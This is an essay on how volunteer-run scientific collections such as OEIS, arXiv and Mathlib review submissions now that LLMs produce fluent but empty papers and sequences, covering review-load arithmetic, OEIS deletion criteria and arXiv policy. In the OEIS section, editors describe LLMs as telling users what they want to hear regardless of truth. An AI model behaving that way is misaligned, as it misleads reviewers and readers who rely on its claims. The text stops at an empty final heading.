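# How Volunteer-Curated Scientific Databases Handle Meaningless Submissions in the Age of AI-Generated Text

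## What volunteer reviewers check, and why fluent nonsense is harder to reject

A volunteer-curated database is a public collection of scientific material in which mainly unpaid reviewers accept, correct or remove entries. For most of these databases' history, reviewers could reject the worst submissions almost at sight, because people who submitted nonsense usually wrote it badly. Reviewers can no longer rely on bad writing to spot nonsense, because large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can write fluent prose, code and proofs on request.

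The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lets someone who has computed 1, 2, 4, 9, 20, 48 look up what the numbers count. The mathematician Neil Sloane began it on file cards in 1964, and it now holds over a third of a million sequences. About 130 editors took over the reviewing from him in 2010, according to OEIS's *Welcome* page. The physicist Paul Ginsparg founded arXiv in 1991. It holds more than three million preprints, which are research papers that authors post before peer review or without it, and has about 300 volunteer moderators, according to Physics Today. Mathlib is the mathematical library of Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang (2026) counted 285,000 theorems and 60 reviewers as of August 2026, and 28 of those reviewers can accept contributions. Wikipedia mostly reviews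 changes after publication. Almost anyone can publish a change at once, and volunteer editors correct or delete it afterwards. SocArXiv and engrXiv are small preprint servers for the social sciences and engineering, and each relies on a small team of moderators.

### Four questions

A reviewer may have to decide whether a submission's content is definite, true, new, and worth keeping. Integer sequences are so small that a sequence can fail any of these tests more or less independently of the others, and OEIS's *Deleted sequences* includes all four failures among its grounds for removal.

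OEIS's *Examples of what not to submit* lists the year in which someone first computed 10^n decimal digits of pi. The editors marked it "Not well-defined!", presumably because people can disagree about which record counts. A worse case appears in *Deleted sequences/2015*, OEIS's log of that year's removals, where Sloane dismissed a draft as "incomprehensible, beyond repair". The same log includes a false entry, an "incorrect duplicate" of 1, 10, 19, 28 and so on, the numbers one more than a multiple of nine. The editors also check for novelty. They deleted a resubmission of the gaps between consecutive primes, and they retired a sequence from the computer scientist Donald Knuth because the database already had a preferable one. Anybody can correctly compute the primes of the form n³ + 2n² + 37n + 73, but the submission is arbitrary because nobody has a reason to pick those coefficients.

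OEIS's *Overview of the contribution process* describes how editors first try to understand the definition and only then check the logic and arithmetic. They could hardly do it the other way round, so an incoherent submission, one with no definite content that a competent reader could check, holds up a reviewer at the start. It is also unpleasant to judge, because the reviewer has to decide whether the text is empty or merely outside their own knowledge.

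Software can take over part of this work. A search finds many duplicates, though it can miss one if the search term is wrong. A proof assistant determines whether a formal proof is valid, but the theorem may still be vacuous. These checks don't settle whether a contribution is worth accepting. In *MathlibPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) collected 15,895 versions of proposed Mathlib contributions that had passed the automatic checks. Of these, 4,486 either changed again before acceptance or never entered the library.

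Not all collections have reviewers consider all four questions. arXiv's moderators check whether a paper belongs in its subject area and would interest professional researchers, but they do not referee it. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of the job, a moderator typically checks ten papers a day in about ten minutes.

### Surface signs

Nobody can follow a physics argument in a minute, but a moderator can notice surface signs in that time. These are features, such as odd formatting or wording, that are quick to read and serve as evidence about the content.

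The best-known list of such signs is the mathematical physicist John Baez's humorous Crackpot Index. Baez moderated a physics discussion group on Usenet, an early network of online forums, and according to a later reprint's editors, the work made him very good at spotting "the tell-tale signs of a physics crackpot" before he quit. A version of the list was circulating by August 1993, when NZ Skeptics' *The Crackpot Index* (1993) tentatively credited him with it. The 1998 text of Baez's *The Crackpot Index* assigns five points for each word in capital letters, five for each mention of "Einstien", and twenty for naming something after yourself. Other items require reading the argument, such as two points for a clearly vacuous statement and fifty for a revolutionary theory without concrete testable predictions. The items that are easy to check are useful because they tend to turn up in the same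 letters as the harder ones. Cranks, meaning persistent contributors of worthless theories who do not respond to correction, rarely tried to make their letters look like a physicist's work.

In 2005 three MIT graduate students showed how easily nonsense could be made to look like a paper. Their program, SCIgen, generated fake computer science papers, with graphs and citations, by inserting jargon into hand-written sentence templates. Their aim, according to MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen* page, was "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence". They sent two papers to a conference, WMSCI 2005, which accepted "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy" and rejected the other, as MIT News reported in *Prank research paper makes the grade*. The acceptance is weak evidence that nonsense can pass review, because the conference took "Rooter" as a non-reviewed paper.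 MIT News also later quoted one of the students calling the event "spammy". SCIgen's papers were formatted like real ones, but their sentences did not connect, and anyone who read a paragraph could see that.

Such signs worked because they took less effort for good contributors to show than for bad ones. Economists would call them costly signals. Suppose that getting past a reviewer's first glance is worth *V* to a contributor, and that showing a given sign of competence takes effort *c* for a good contributor and *C* for a bad one, measured on the same scale. The sign separates the two groups when *c* < *V* < *C*. Someone who has spent years in a field can write ten pages in its idiom with little effort, while an outsider used to need those same years to do it. Once *C* falls below *V*, bad contributors show the sign too, and it no longer separates the groups.

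Ginsparg told the ethnographer Ranjit Singh (2025) that, while they were on a hiking trail, his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes they had a formatted paper with figures and references, instructions for submitting it to arXiv, and advice to register with an institutional email address. For decades arXiv's moderators had quickly scanned papers for signs that an author did not know the field, a method Ginsparg calls "the one look approximation to peer review". He said that the abstract and even single paragraphs of a machine-written paper can look reasonable, and that the gaps show only when a reader tries to follow the logic. engrXiv (2025) reported a similar problem from around mid-2025, when AI tools began to produce engineering papers "coherent enough to pass a casual glance". Its moderators came to decline roughly half of submissions.

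Statistical evidence suggests that polished writing is a less reliable sign of quality when an LLM helped produce it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They estimated from each abstract whether its authors had used an LLM, scored how complex the writing was, and checked which of the preprints posted since 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed venue. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but with a worse chance among LLM-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

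These are correlations, and the detection method misses authors who edit heavily. Ginsparg also co-wrote the paper, so the paper is not independent support for his view. Still, a reversal is worse for reviewers than noise, because reviewers who keep trusting good prose will do worse than chance.

Judging papers by their polished prose was unfair to competent researchers who had difficulty writing in English. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after adopting LLMs, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions raised their output by 43 to 89 percent, depending on the preprint server, compared with 24 to 46 percent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Polish no longer helps moderators judge a paper, but some of the polished papers they now see are good ones that would once have looked bad.

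Reviewers could look for signs that a machine wrote the text, but those signs change. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked vocabulary in 2.5 million full papers and found that "delve", the notorious marker of ChatGPT's style, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. They also found that most trends in scientific writing from before 2023 continued. That is evidence against a general collapse, but their sample consists of papers in arXiv and in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, so it excludes submissions that arXiv's moderators rejected.

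### The arithmetic of review load

Review load is the time needed to review submissions relative to the time reviewers have. If reading a submission takes *r* minutes and a share *p* of submissions is good, reviewers spend an average of *r*/*p* minutes per accepted item, because they also read the bad ones.

In an invented example, a collection receives 100 submissions a day, 50 of them good, and each takes ten minutes to read. Reviewers therefore spend 10 ÷ ½ = 20 minutes per accepted item. If submissions triple to 300 while the good ones stay at 50, the share of good submissions, *p*, falls to one sixth, and the time per accepted item rises to 60 minutes. Reviewers then work three times as long to add the same 50 items a day.

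That version leaves out the quick glance. Suppose reviewers first glance at every submission for one minute, which removes some of the bad ones and none of the good ones, and then read the rest for ten minutes each.

| Invented case | Submissions a day | Bad ones the glance removes | Reviewer minutes a day | Minutes per accepted item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 40 of 50 | 700 | 14 |
| Volume triples, glance still works | 300 | 200 of 250 | 1,300 | 26 |
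| Volume triples, glance mostly fails | 300 | 50 of 250 | 2,800 | 56 |

With these figures, the extra volume alone adds 600 minutes of reviewing a day, and another 1,500 are added because reviewers can no longer reject fluent nonsense at a glance. Glancing first then saves almost no time, since reading every submission in full would take 3,000 minutes.

A queue grows without limit when more work arrives each day than reviewers can do, that is, when *a* × *t* > *M*, where *a* is the number of submissions a day, *t* is the average number of minutes spent on each, and *M* is the number of reviewer minutes available a day. (When the two sides are equal, random variation is enough to make the queue grow indefinitely.) With 2,000 reviewer minutes a day, the invented collection has enough time for the first two cases and can clear a backlog after a bad week. In the third case it falls 800 minutes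 further behind every day, and after a month the backlog equals twelve days of work for all the reviewers.

Real queues don't grow forever, because contributors give up or editors change the rules, so a stable backlog can hide considerable strain. Backlogs of similar length can also have very different waits. OEIS's *Why are my submissions taking so long to be accepted* reported that the database often received more than 100 submissions a day and had more than 300 drafts in the stack, which would mean an average wait of about three days. Xie and colleagues cite a Mathlib backlog of roughly 300 with a median wait of around two weeks. Waits within OEIS vary widely too, because editors take well-prepared drafts first. One contributor to the OEIS wiki says a sequence should take about an hour to prepare and considers much less than that a red flag, but an LLM can make a five-minute draft look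 like an hour's work.

The model underestimates reviewers' work in one respect, because it assumes they read each item once and are then finished with it. Volunteers on open-source software projects review outsiders' code in much the same way. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, the PyTorch developer ezyang describes the worst case as a careful review to which the contributor never replies.

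### Extractive contributions

The LLVM project, which develops widely used tools for building compilers, calls this problem an "extractive contribution". A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and a mistake in one can spread to every program it builds, so reviewing changes is slow and laborious. LLVM's policy on AI tools applies the term to sending maintainers unreviewed output from a large language model, because this extracts design and review work from them. The idea comes from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*, which describes a contribution as extractive when the work of reviewing and merging it outweighs its benefit to the project's producers. LLVM's "golden rule" makes contributors responsible for ensuring that their work is worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it.

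Eghbal's definition of an extractive contribution doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. A contribution written by hand can be extractive, and LLM-written code may be well worth having if its sender has checked it and can explain it.

A reviewer cannot know the value of a submission before reading it. If good submissions are worth *v* minutes of reviewer time and bad ones nothing, opening the next item is worthwhile on average only when *p* × *v* is more than *r*, or when *v* is more than *r*/*p*. In the invented collection, that threshold rose from 20 minutes to 60. Modest good contributions, worth perhaps half an hour each, were worth opening before the flood of bad submissions but not after it, although the contributions themselves had not changed. In this way, bad submissions crowd out good ones that no reviewer has opened.

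Newcomers are likely to suffer most. LLVM's maintainers used to review nearly any change, because posting one was a sign that somebody might become a long-term contributor. Like the other surface signs, this one now takes little effort to produce.

LLVM's developers argued over the term. In the discussion thread *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, from late 2025, one warned that applying the label amounts to an accusation, which some maintainers will make and others will not. He imagined a poor AI-written change with three reviewers, where two back away and the third, a colleague of the author, approves it. Another developer agreed that a high-quality contribution for a niche processor should not fail merely because it takes long to review and few people will use it. The adopted policy states that nobody can weigh these factors objectively and leaves the judgment to the maintainers. That seems to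 me an accurate description of review, but it gives a rejected contributor little basis for an appeal.

The idea has since reached the OEIS. In a post to its mailing list, *3 articles about AI in latest "Nature"*, Sloane (2026) suggested presuming any sequence submitted by AI to be wrong unless someone has certified it. One member recommended LLVM's concept in reply, and another objected that such a two-way classification would probably become a tool of suppression.

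Both communities are looking for a new signal that is harder for bad contributors to produce than for good ones. In the LLVM thread, one developer proposed that contributors write the description of their change themselves, a "ticket price" that is trivial for anyone who understands the work. ezyang would give an unknown contributor one chance, then ask for "some more costly signal" before giving them more attention. Writing a description takes an honest newcomer a few minutes, but someone willing to have an LLM write it, and to run the result through one of the "humanizer" programs that Sloane's post mentions, can skip that work. The requirement therefore works as a filter only as long as reviewers can tell who wrote the description.

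## The OEIS: rejecting arbitrary number sequences

The OEIS makes contributors do much of the work before an editor reviews a submission. According to the OEIS's *Contributing a New Sequence or a Comment on an Existing Sequence*, it doesn't accept anonymous submissions, so contributors must first open an account. They should then search the database for their sequence without its first couple of terms, since two people can start the same sequence at different points.

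### From draft to entry

When a contributor opens the submission form, the software reserves the next free A-number, which is the entry's identifier (the Fibonacci numbers are A000045). Saving the draft for the first time sets its status to "editing". The contributor then fills in a definition, the terms, worked examples and related entries, and should explain why the sequence is interesting. Anyone who states that a sequence has infinitely many terms needs a proof, and without one must write "It appears that". Editors are supposed to leave the draft alone while its status is "editing", according to OEIS's *Instructions For Associate Editors*.

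The contributor clicks a button to change the status to "proposed", and an editor may look at the draft within minutes or after a couple of months. Editors put their questions in "pink box" comments under the draft. These don't appear in the published entry, but they stay in its history, where anyone can read them. An editor may also fix the grammar, add a program, or send the draft back to "editing". Once an associate editor or an editor-in-chief is satisfied, they mark the draft as reviewed. An editor-in-chief then checks it a last time and approves it, which publishes it immediately. Later changes go through a shorter version of the same steps.

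If the editors reject a draft, they delete it, record the reason in a public log, and free the number for someone else. On 22 July 2023, for example, they deleted two unrelated drafts numbered A364134 less than nine hours apart, according to OEIS's *Deleted sequences/2023* (2023). But if a long-published entry turns out to be wrong or a duplicate, they keep it and mark it "dead", so that older citations of its number do not end up pointing to a different sequence.

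The OEIS's grounds for deletion include duplication, errors, ambiguous definitions, too few terms (usually under four), unacceptable language, and more than three months' wait as a draft, usually because the author stopped answering. Two other grounds depend on taste: "too artificial or contrived" and "not of general interest", which the editors shorten to NOGI.

The OEIS rejects some sequences because they are no use to people looking up a sequence by its terms. If a submitter knows only that a sequence begins 1, 2, 3, 4, adding it wouldn't help, because 9,363 entries already matched those terms when the editors wrote their advice. Other rejected sequences are simply odd, such as the experience points that a certain class of Pokémon needs to reach level *n*, and the palindromes formed by joining a semiprime (a product of two primes) to a Fibonacci number.

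### Limits on drafts

Before the OEIS moved to a wiki, Sloane personally reviewed an average of 45 emailed suggestions a day, according to Science News' *The pattern collector*. By 2023 the OEIS had about 170 volunteer editors, around 40 of them editors-in-chief, and received more than 500 new sequences and amendments a week (OEIS Foundation, 2023). Only an editor-in-chief can approve a submission, so each had more than twelve a week to handle on average, and the queue was growing. The foundation decided to hire a full-time managing editor and set out to raise a $3 million endowment to cover the post's cost of about $150,000 a year.

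In May 2019, the editors cut the number of submissions a contributor may have pending from seven to three because they were "drowning in submissions", according to OEIS's *Why am I limited to 3 submissions*. They can raise the limit for people whose submissions need little correction. One editor compares this to a pilot's licence, saying that anyone who needs the fire truck at every landing stays at three.

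A cap on pending drafts limits people more when their drafts cause more trouble. A contributor with three slots whose drafts each take *W* days to clear can submit at most 3/*W* drafts a day. That allows one draft a day if each clears in three days, but only 18 a year if each takes two months, compared with 42 a year under a seven-slot cap. Editors strengthen the effect because they tend to take well-prepared drafts first.

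The cap works less well when many people submit drafts. It still limits each contributor, but LLMs let many more people reach it, and a hundred contributors at their limit are enough to produce 300 drafts.

A second rule covers single drafts that take up too much time. OEIS's *Instructions For Editors In Chief* calls them "War and Peace" submissions because of their long pink box comments. If a contributor has not produced a satisfactory draft after a month and a huge number of edits, an editor-in-chief should reject it and recycle the number. The editor who wrote the rule had recently rejected a draft after two months and more than 125 edits. A contributor whose idea has some merit can wait a couple of weeks and resubmit a clean version. The editors apply the rule, though not always on time. In October 2023 Sloane deleted a draft that still lacked a clear definition after a month and invited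 its author to start over. OEIS's *Deleted sequences/2022* (2022) records another that was still unclear after six weeks.

The OEIS publishes no rejection rate, but its 2023 deletion log allows a rough estimate. The log has about 520 entries, a few of which cover several numbers. Its A-numbers rise from about A359,400 in early January to about A368,500 in late December, so some 9,000 new numbers came into use that year. Deletions would then be about 6 percent of new sequences. That figure includes some old duplicates and drafts that authors withdrew themselves, among them two of Sloane's own, so outright refusals were rarer. At 9,000 a year, new sequences probably made up only about a third of the weekly traffic, and most of the editors' reviewing probably went to changes to existing entries.

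These figures do not show how many submissions were machine-written. The editors did not mention AI in their stated reasons for deletion in 2023, and the OEIS has published neither a count of AI submissions nor a dated figure for its 2026 backlog.

### What "arbitrary computation" means

On 15 August 2026, Neel asked SeqFan, the OEIS's mailing list, what editors mean when they reject a sequence as an "arbitrary computation" (Neel 2026, *Understanding of Terminology*). Sean Irvine, an OEIS editor, replied that they use the phrase when somebody has clearly generated a sequence with a program, but the submission has no mathematics attached or depends on arbitrary rules or values. Editors also use "random computation" when the choice of parameters is random, though the numbers themselves are not. In his view, both come from people who run some code without asking what the output might mean. Some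 submitters can justify their sequence when an editor asks, but the editors often end up rejecting it.

Another member of the list, Allan Wechsler, made up an example. Let A(0) = 7 and A(1) = 3, and for every later term let A(*n*+2) be the *n*th Fibonacci number plus 5. The Fibonacci numbers start 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each being the sum of the two before it. So A(2) = 0 + 5 = 5, A(3) = 1 + 5 = 6, A(4) = 1 + 5 = 6 and A(5) = 2 + 5 = 7, and the sequence runs:

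7, 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 10, 13, 18, 26, 39, …

The sequence's definition fixes every term, anyone can check the arithmetic, and a few lines of code will produce as many terms as the database needs. The sequence even has a tidy pattern, with each term from A(4) onwards 5 less than the sum of the previous two. An editor who checked only for clarity and correctness would have to accept it.

Wechsler would refuse A(*n*) unless somebody could motivate its "particular weird choices", such as starting with 7 and not 6, or adding 5 and not 0. By motivation he means that the same sequence turns up somewhere in mathematics other than as the output of this recipe. If A(*n*) happened to count the "semi-truncated Terwilliger complexes in *n* dimensions", he would want it in the database straight away. The 7 and 3 would then be the number of such complexes in dimensions 0 and 1 rather than anybody's choice,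 and it would be a small discovery that the later counts are Fibonacci numbers plus 5.

A program that inspects only the terms and the formula therefore cannot tell whether a sequence is arbitrary. That depends on whether other mathematics leads to the sequence, which also determines whether anyone will ever look it up. Joerg Arndt, an editor and a trustee of the OEIS Foundation, suggested a similar test in the same thread. He asks what a reader can learn from the sequence, and finds that the answer is depressingly often "Nothing at all."

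Editors can still measure how suspicious a recipe is. In *Is this sequence interesting*, Charles Greathouse, an OEIS editor-in-chief, proposes counting how many different sequences one could make with parameters no larger than those the submitter chose. He presents this as his own view, not as an OEIS standard. The powers of 2 pass, but there are well over a thousand equally good alternatives to the powers of 1652. His harder case is a linear recurrence, in which each term is a fixed combination of earlier ones, with four coefficients (4, −4, 0, 2) and four starting values (1, 4, 1, 4). Each of these eight numbers could be any integer from −4 to 4, which gives 9⁸, or about 43 million, possible sequences. Unless something singles this one out, accepting it would commit the editors to accepting all the others on the same grounds.

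By the same method, Wechsler's recipe has 8³ = 512 variants if each of its three free numbers (7, 3 and 5) can be any whole number from 0 to 7. If any of the 360,000 sequences that the OEIS held in 2023 could also replace the Fibonacci numbers, there are more than 180 million variants.

In the OEIS deletion logs for 2022 and 2023, "arbitrary large parameter" appears repeatedly as a reason for deletion. In December 2022 an editor removed the decimal expansions of 59/91 and 69/91, which repeat the blocks 648351 and 758241 forever. Every fraction has a decimal expansion, so there is no more reason to list these two than any others.

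The count only helps editors decide when to ask for a reason. They must still judge the reason given, and people disagree about that. OEIS's *Complaints About Editing* records a 2017 dispute over a sequence that the editors had rejected twice, once as too obscure and once as a repost. A contributor unconnected to its author defended it, noting that 2cos(π*n*/2^*m*) can always be written as nested square roots of 2 with some pattern of plus and minus signs, and that the sequence encoded those patterns. It also equalled one existing OEIS sequence applied to another, a link he found unexpected. This looks like a motivation by Wechsler's standard.

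Sloane still refused it as not of general interest. He wrote that the definition was very involved, the numbers looked random, and the chance of anyone searching for them was zero. He added that the database would be too big to use if it accepted every sequence with a mathematical definition, and that the editors do not expect to have to justify their decisions. A contributor who remains unhappy can appeal to an ombudsman, a volunteer who helps resolve disputes. Sloane's argument about search is reasonable, but an outsider would have little idea from his answer of how much motivation would have been enough.

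The OEIS also applies its standards inconsistently. In *Is This Sequence Interesting?*, Munafo complains about A041014 to A042937, a block of entries that somebody generated with a program and added in bulk in the 1990s. These 1,924 entries give the numerators and denominators of the best fractional approximations to the square roots of the 962 non-square integers from 11 to 1000, and Munafo considers them junk. He also submitted some fast-growing sequences of his own with complicated, hand-picked formulas, and was surprised when the editors accepted them without hesitation.

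Munafo nonetheless argues that the OEIS should lean towards accepting sequences. A needless entry does little harm, because the search engine ranks popular sequences first, while a wrongly rejected sequence is unavailable to anyone who needs it. This argument holds as long as needless entries arrive slowly. One person generated the 1,924 square-root entries with one program, and they make up about half a percent of the database. The argument is much weaker when anybody can do the same in an afternoon.

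*The Imp*, by Greathouse, is a fable about this kind of contributor. An imp loose in the OEIS picks a few small numbers at random, builds a linear recurrence from them, and computes the right number of terms. It knows about generating functions and several programming languages, but fills in those fields only some of the time so that it is harder to catch. At other times it applies a random transformation to a random existing sequence. Its arithmetic is always correct. Greathouse asks honest contributors to explain their motivation so that editors don't mistake their work for the imp's. That was reasonable advice when an imp would have struggled to invent a motivation, but an LLM can write one for any sequence, so an editor now has to check whether the stated connection exists.

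### The ban on AI-written submissions

The OEIS forbids contributors to use text-generating AI to create submissions, including new sequences, comments, and updates. Its policy specifically names submissions so largely produced by an AI that the sender "could not reasonably be considered the direct and controlling author". It also names sequences sent in bulk or in series that were generated by an LLM "or any other automated, mechanical, or programmatic process".

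The OEIS editors wrote that they were following the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science* and had banned LLMs in the writing of papers. Their own ban came after 12 October 2023, the date of a *Nature* story they cite. Their own reason is that an LLM is like an assistant who tells you what they think you want to hear, without regard to the truth, so nobody can assume that anything it asserts is correct.

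Models have settled many open conjectures from the OEIS, but there is still good reason to distrust their statements about mathematics. In August 2026 Antti Karttunen warned the mailing list in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026) that one claimed disproof was certainly false, because the AI agent had confused one sequence with another.

Replying to Sloane in July 2026, Robert McKone pointed out that people have an LLM write and test a program that computes the terms of a sequence, rather than having it write out the terms itself. The model's tendency to please is then a much weaker reason to distrust the numbers, because an editor can run the code.

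In *benchmarking some AI*, posted to the mailing list that month, van Tol (2026) described using an AI tool to write code for A295344, the largest number of lattice points (points with whole-number coordinates) that a circle of radius *n* can cover. He allowed only exact arithmetic, with no decimal approximations and no brute force. An early version took a few minutes to produce 200 terms. After working many hours a day for more than a week, he was on version 20. He wrote that in earlier projects he had thrown away most of the AI's lines, and that the tool had mostly been "a good typing assistant".

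Another member, Brad Klee, had an AI produce a program for the same sequence almost on the first attempt. For a related sequence, Klee reported that his AI-assisted code took six minutes on a single processor core to reproduce the 1,000 terms that another contributor had tabulated. That agreement is decent evidence that the terms are right. Klee also passed on the AI's assessment that his algorithm and van Tol's were about equally fast in the long run, but added that he had not verified it. He was distinguishing the AI's unverified assessment from the results of running its code, a distinction that the ban's stated reason misses.

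Code can still give the wrong numbers. It may round badly, and in 2023 Sloane deleted a human contributor's sequence because its terms came from unreliable floating-point calculation. A program may also compute something slightly different from the definition. For example, a circle of radius 1 can contain at most five lattice points if points on the edge count (a point and its four neighbours), but only four if they do not. Two programs based on the same misreading of the definition will give the same wrong numbers, so a second program from the same model is a weaker check than one written by somebody else.

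But an LLM could also write a correct program for Wechsler's sequence, or for any of its 180 million relatives, in seconds. The ban's stated reason would not apply to that submission, because every number in it would be correct. To justify rejecting it, the editors would need their older objection to arbitrary computations, which applies to people and machines alike.

The rule against bulk submissions already goes beyond the stated reason. It would also cover 2,000 correct sequences of square-root approximations generated by a simple program without an LLM. The rule makes sense as a way to protect editors' time, and that seems a stronger basis for the ban than the unreliability of models, which has been shrinking.

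How far the ban applies to honest work is less clear. Its opening sentence forbids any use of an LLM in creating a submission, which seems to include the code. But the authorship clause suggests that someone like van Tol, who dictates the method and rewrites the result, is still the controlling author. He openly discussed his AI-written code while editing the related entries, and nobody who replied mentioned the ban.

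### Sloane's proposal to presume AI submissions wrong

Sloane had just read in *Nature* about fraudulent cancer papers that cite one another to collect citations when he proposed that AI submissions be presumed wrong unless certified. Klee observed that the existing rule already seemed to treat any AI submission as "both wrong and illegal." On that reading, Sloane's proposal would loosen the rules, because it would let submitters show that an AI-written sequence is correct, whereas a ban excludes even correct ones.

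Sloane did not define "certified", but the OEIS has a working sense of the word for the terms of a sequence. In 2023 he deleted two submissions because their terms were "not fully certified". A published source or an independent calculation could certify them. In *OEIS comments on method of computation* (2026), a thread from January, members had already discussed asking contributors to state how they computed their terms. Tomas Rokicki thought a link to the code might work best, since some methods are hard to describe briefly. Knowing the method would help an editor with any submission, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

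People on the list objected for different reasons. Jeremy Kun, who had recommended the LLVM policy, liked that its rules follow from values the project's members had discussed at length, and he thought the OEIS needed to start from its own values. Klee, who had objected to LLVM's label, wanted to keep holding the human contributor responsible. He proposed judging AI-assisted work by its failure rate and accepting it once testing gave editors as much confidence in it as they have in human work. This standard is fair in principle, but the OEIS doesn't record which submissions used AI, so its editors have no failure rate to compare.

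Thomas Scheuerle argued that an AI working with a proof assistant such as Lean could be trustworthy and hard for most people to beat, though he thought human review would remain extremely important. Such a combination could certify a formula in the OEIS or a claim that a sequence is infinite. Lean could also verify that Wechsler's sequence satisfies A(*n*) = A(*n*−1) + A(*n*−2) − 5 from the fifth term on, but the proof would not make the sequence any less pointless.

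A presumption against AI submissions also works only if editors can identify them. Contributors could avoid the extra work of certification by not disclosing that they used a model, with or without a program to disguise the text, so the rule would mainly burden those who are honest. Asking every contributor for the same evidence would remove the incentive to hide AI use, but would also mean more work for people who compute their sequences by hand.

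The thread ended without a decision. OEIS's *Main Page* still listed the AI policy among its guidelines in July 2026. In August, Neel asked about arbitrary computations, and none of the editors who answered mentioned AI or a new rule. No later change to the ban is known.

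## arXiv: endorsement, submission limits and the one-year ban

The OEIS forbids contributors from using a language model to write submissions, but arXiv allows it. Authors who make significant use of text-generating AI must report it, as they would an instrument or a software package. They may not list the AI as an author, and each human author is responsible for everything in the paper, including the parts a machine wrote. Moderators therefore cannot reject a paper just because a machine wrote it.

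### What the moderators decide

arXiv asks for "topical and refereeable scientific contributions" in its *Submission Guidelines*. A refereeable paper is one that a specialist could sensibly review, whether or not it would pass. This includes a proof with a mistake, because a referee can find the mistake, but excludes an incoherent submission.

The moderators are volunteers with the highest degree in their field, usually a doctorate. They see papers before arXiv announces them, and can move a paper to another subject category, hold it for a closer look, or refuse it. They can refuse a paper for reasons such as careless preparation, plagiarism, a lack of originality or significance, or because it isn't substantive research, as with course projects. Authors don't receive a review. They can appeal, but arXiv may ask for publication in a journal before it considers the appeal, and its decision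 is final and comes without feedback. arXiv still refuses some papers that journals have published.

Accepting a paper by mistake is hard to undo because arXiv treats announced papers as part of the permanent scholarly record. It can withdraw a paper that breaks its rules, but it considers removal requests only when the submitter had no legal right to post the work. arXiv's moderators also have to accept or refuse what the author wrote, whereas OEIS editors can rewrite a poor entry themselves.

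### Cranks before language models

arXiv's older defences against cranks took up little of the moderators' time. Since 2004 it has used endorsement, in which an active author in a field vouches for someone who is submitting there for the first time. The newcomer sends the endorser a six-character code, and the endorser enters it on a form and votes for or against. Endorsers need not read the paper closely or check that it is correct. arXiv asks them to refuse people who don't know the basic facts of the field or whose work has no connection with current research, which is a fair description of most cranks. Most academics never had to ask anyone, because arXiv endorsed them automatically on the strength of a university email address.

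Moderators could also reclassify a paper. Many physicists and mathematicians regard general physics and general mathematics as the categories for papers that moderators doubt but don't want to refuse. A specialist who reads only the daily list for particle theory never sees the papers moved there.

arXiv also used software to compare the words in a new paper with those in papers it already held and to flag copied passages. Ginsparg found that the frequencies of ordinary words such as "the" and "of" were enough to separate SCIgen's fake papers from real ones. Outsiders' wording tended to stand out too, but the comparison is much less useful to moderators for judging the output of a language model, which has learned from the field's own papers.

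arXiv tells people whose papers it has delayed or refused to expect closer scrutiny of later submissions, and it can restrict an author to submitting work that a conventional journal has published.

In 2009 Philip Gibbs, a physicist working outside academia, opened viXra (arXiv spelled backwards), a rival server for people whom arXiv had turned away or who could not find an endorser. It requires no endorsement and refuses very little. arXiv's refusals are easier to defend because the author of a refused paper can still publish it on viXra. But viXra is a poor substitute for somebody with a sound paper, because it holds so many worthless papers that few specialists look there. viXra has since opened a separate site for papers written with AI assistance.

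### How fast submissions grew

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's own figures for three Septembers over a ten-year span. Physics Today reported an average of roughly 24,000 submissions a month at the start of 2026. The Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), citing a report in *Nature*, reported about 30,000 a month from March to July.

| Period | Submissions a month |
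|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| Start of 2026 (average) | about 24,000 |
| March to July 2026 | about 30,000 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

Submissions grew by about 10 percent a year over the first eight years and by about 40 percent a year over the next two. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reported that arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while the other categories roughly doubled.

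Doubtful papers exhaust arXiv's moderators more than the quick first look at every submission, because each one takes far longer. arXiv describes its volunteers as spending about a minute on a paper. At that pace, a first look at each of September's 40,363 submissions takes 673 hours, or a little over two hours for each of 300 moderators for the month. If one paper in ten needed twenty minutes of reading and discussion, those papers would take another 1,345 hours. The one-in-ten proportion is invented, but it fits what arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026). He said that rejection rates had climbed, and that the number of submissions held for review by moderators or software had climbed faster still. September's papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris, or more than one for every five submissions.

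### Peer review for surveys and position papers

arXiv acted first in computer science. Under a rule it announced on 31 October 2025, authors of review articles (also called surveys) and position papers in that field must get them through peer review at a journal or conference before submitting them, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). Authors have to send proof of acceptance, and without it arXiv will probably refuse the paper.

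Surveys are among the easiest papers for a language model to write because they need no experiments or new results. In its announcement, quoted by HKUST Library, arXiv blamed generative AI for making papers without new results "fast and easy to write". The Decoder reported that many of the surveys arXiv received were little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv described the change as one of practice, since surveys and position papers had never been on its list of accepted content and moderators had accepted them at their discretion. It said it might extend the practice to other fields if they had similar surges in submissions.

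The rule saves moderators a lot of time, because they now only look for a letter of acceptance instead of judging whether a survey adds anything. But it depends on the type of paper, so an author can avoid it by adding a small experiment to a thin survey and calling it a research article. It also delays good surveys, which can be out of date by the time a journal accepts them if the subject changes every few months.

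### Endorsement and newcomers

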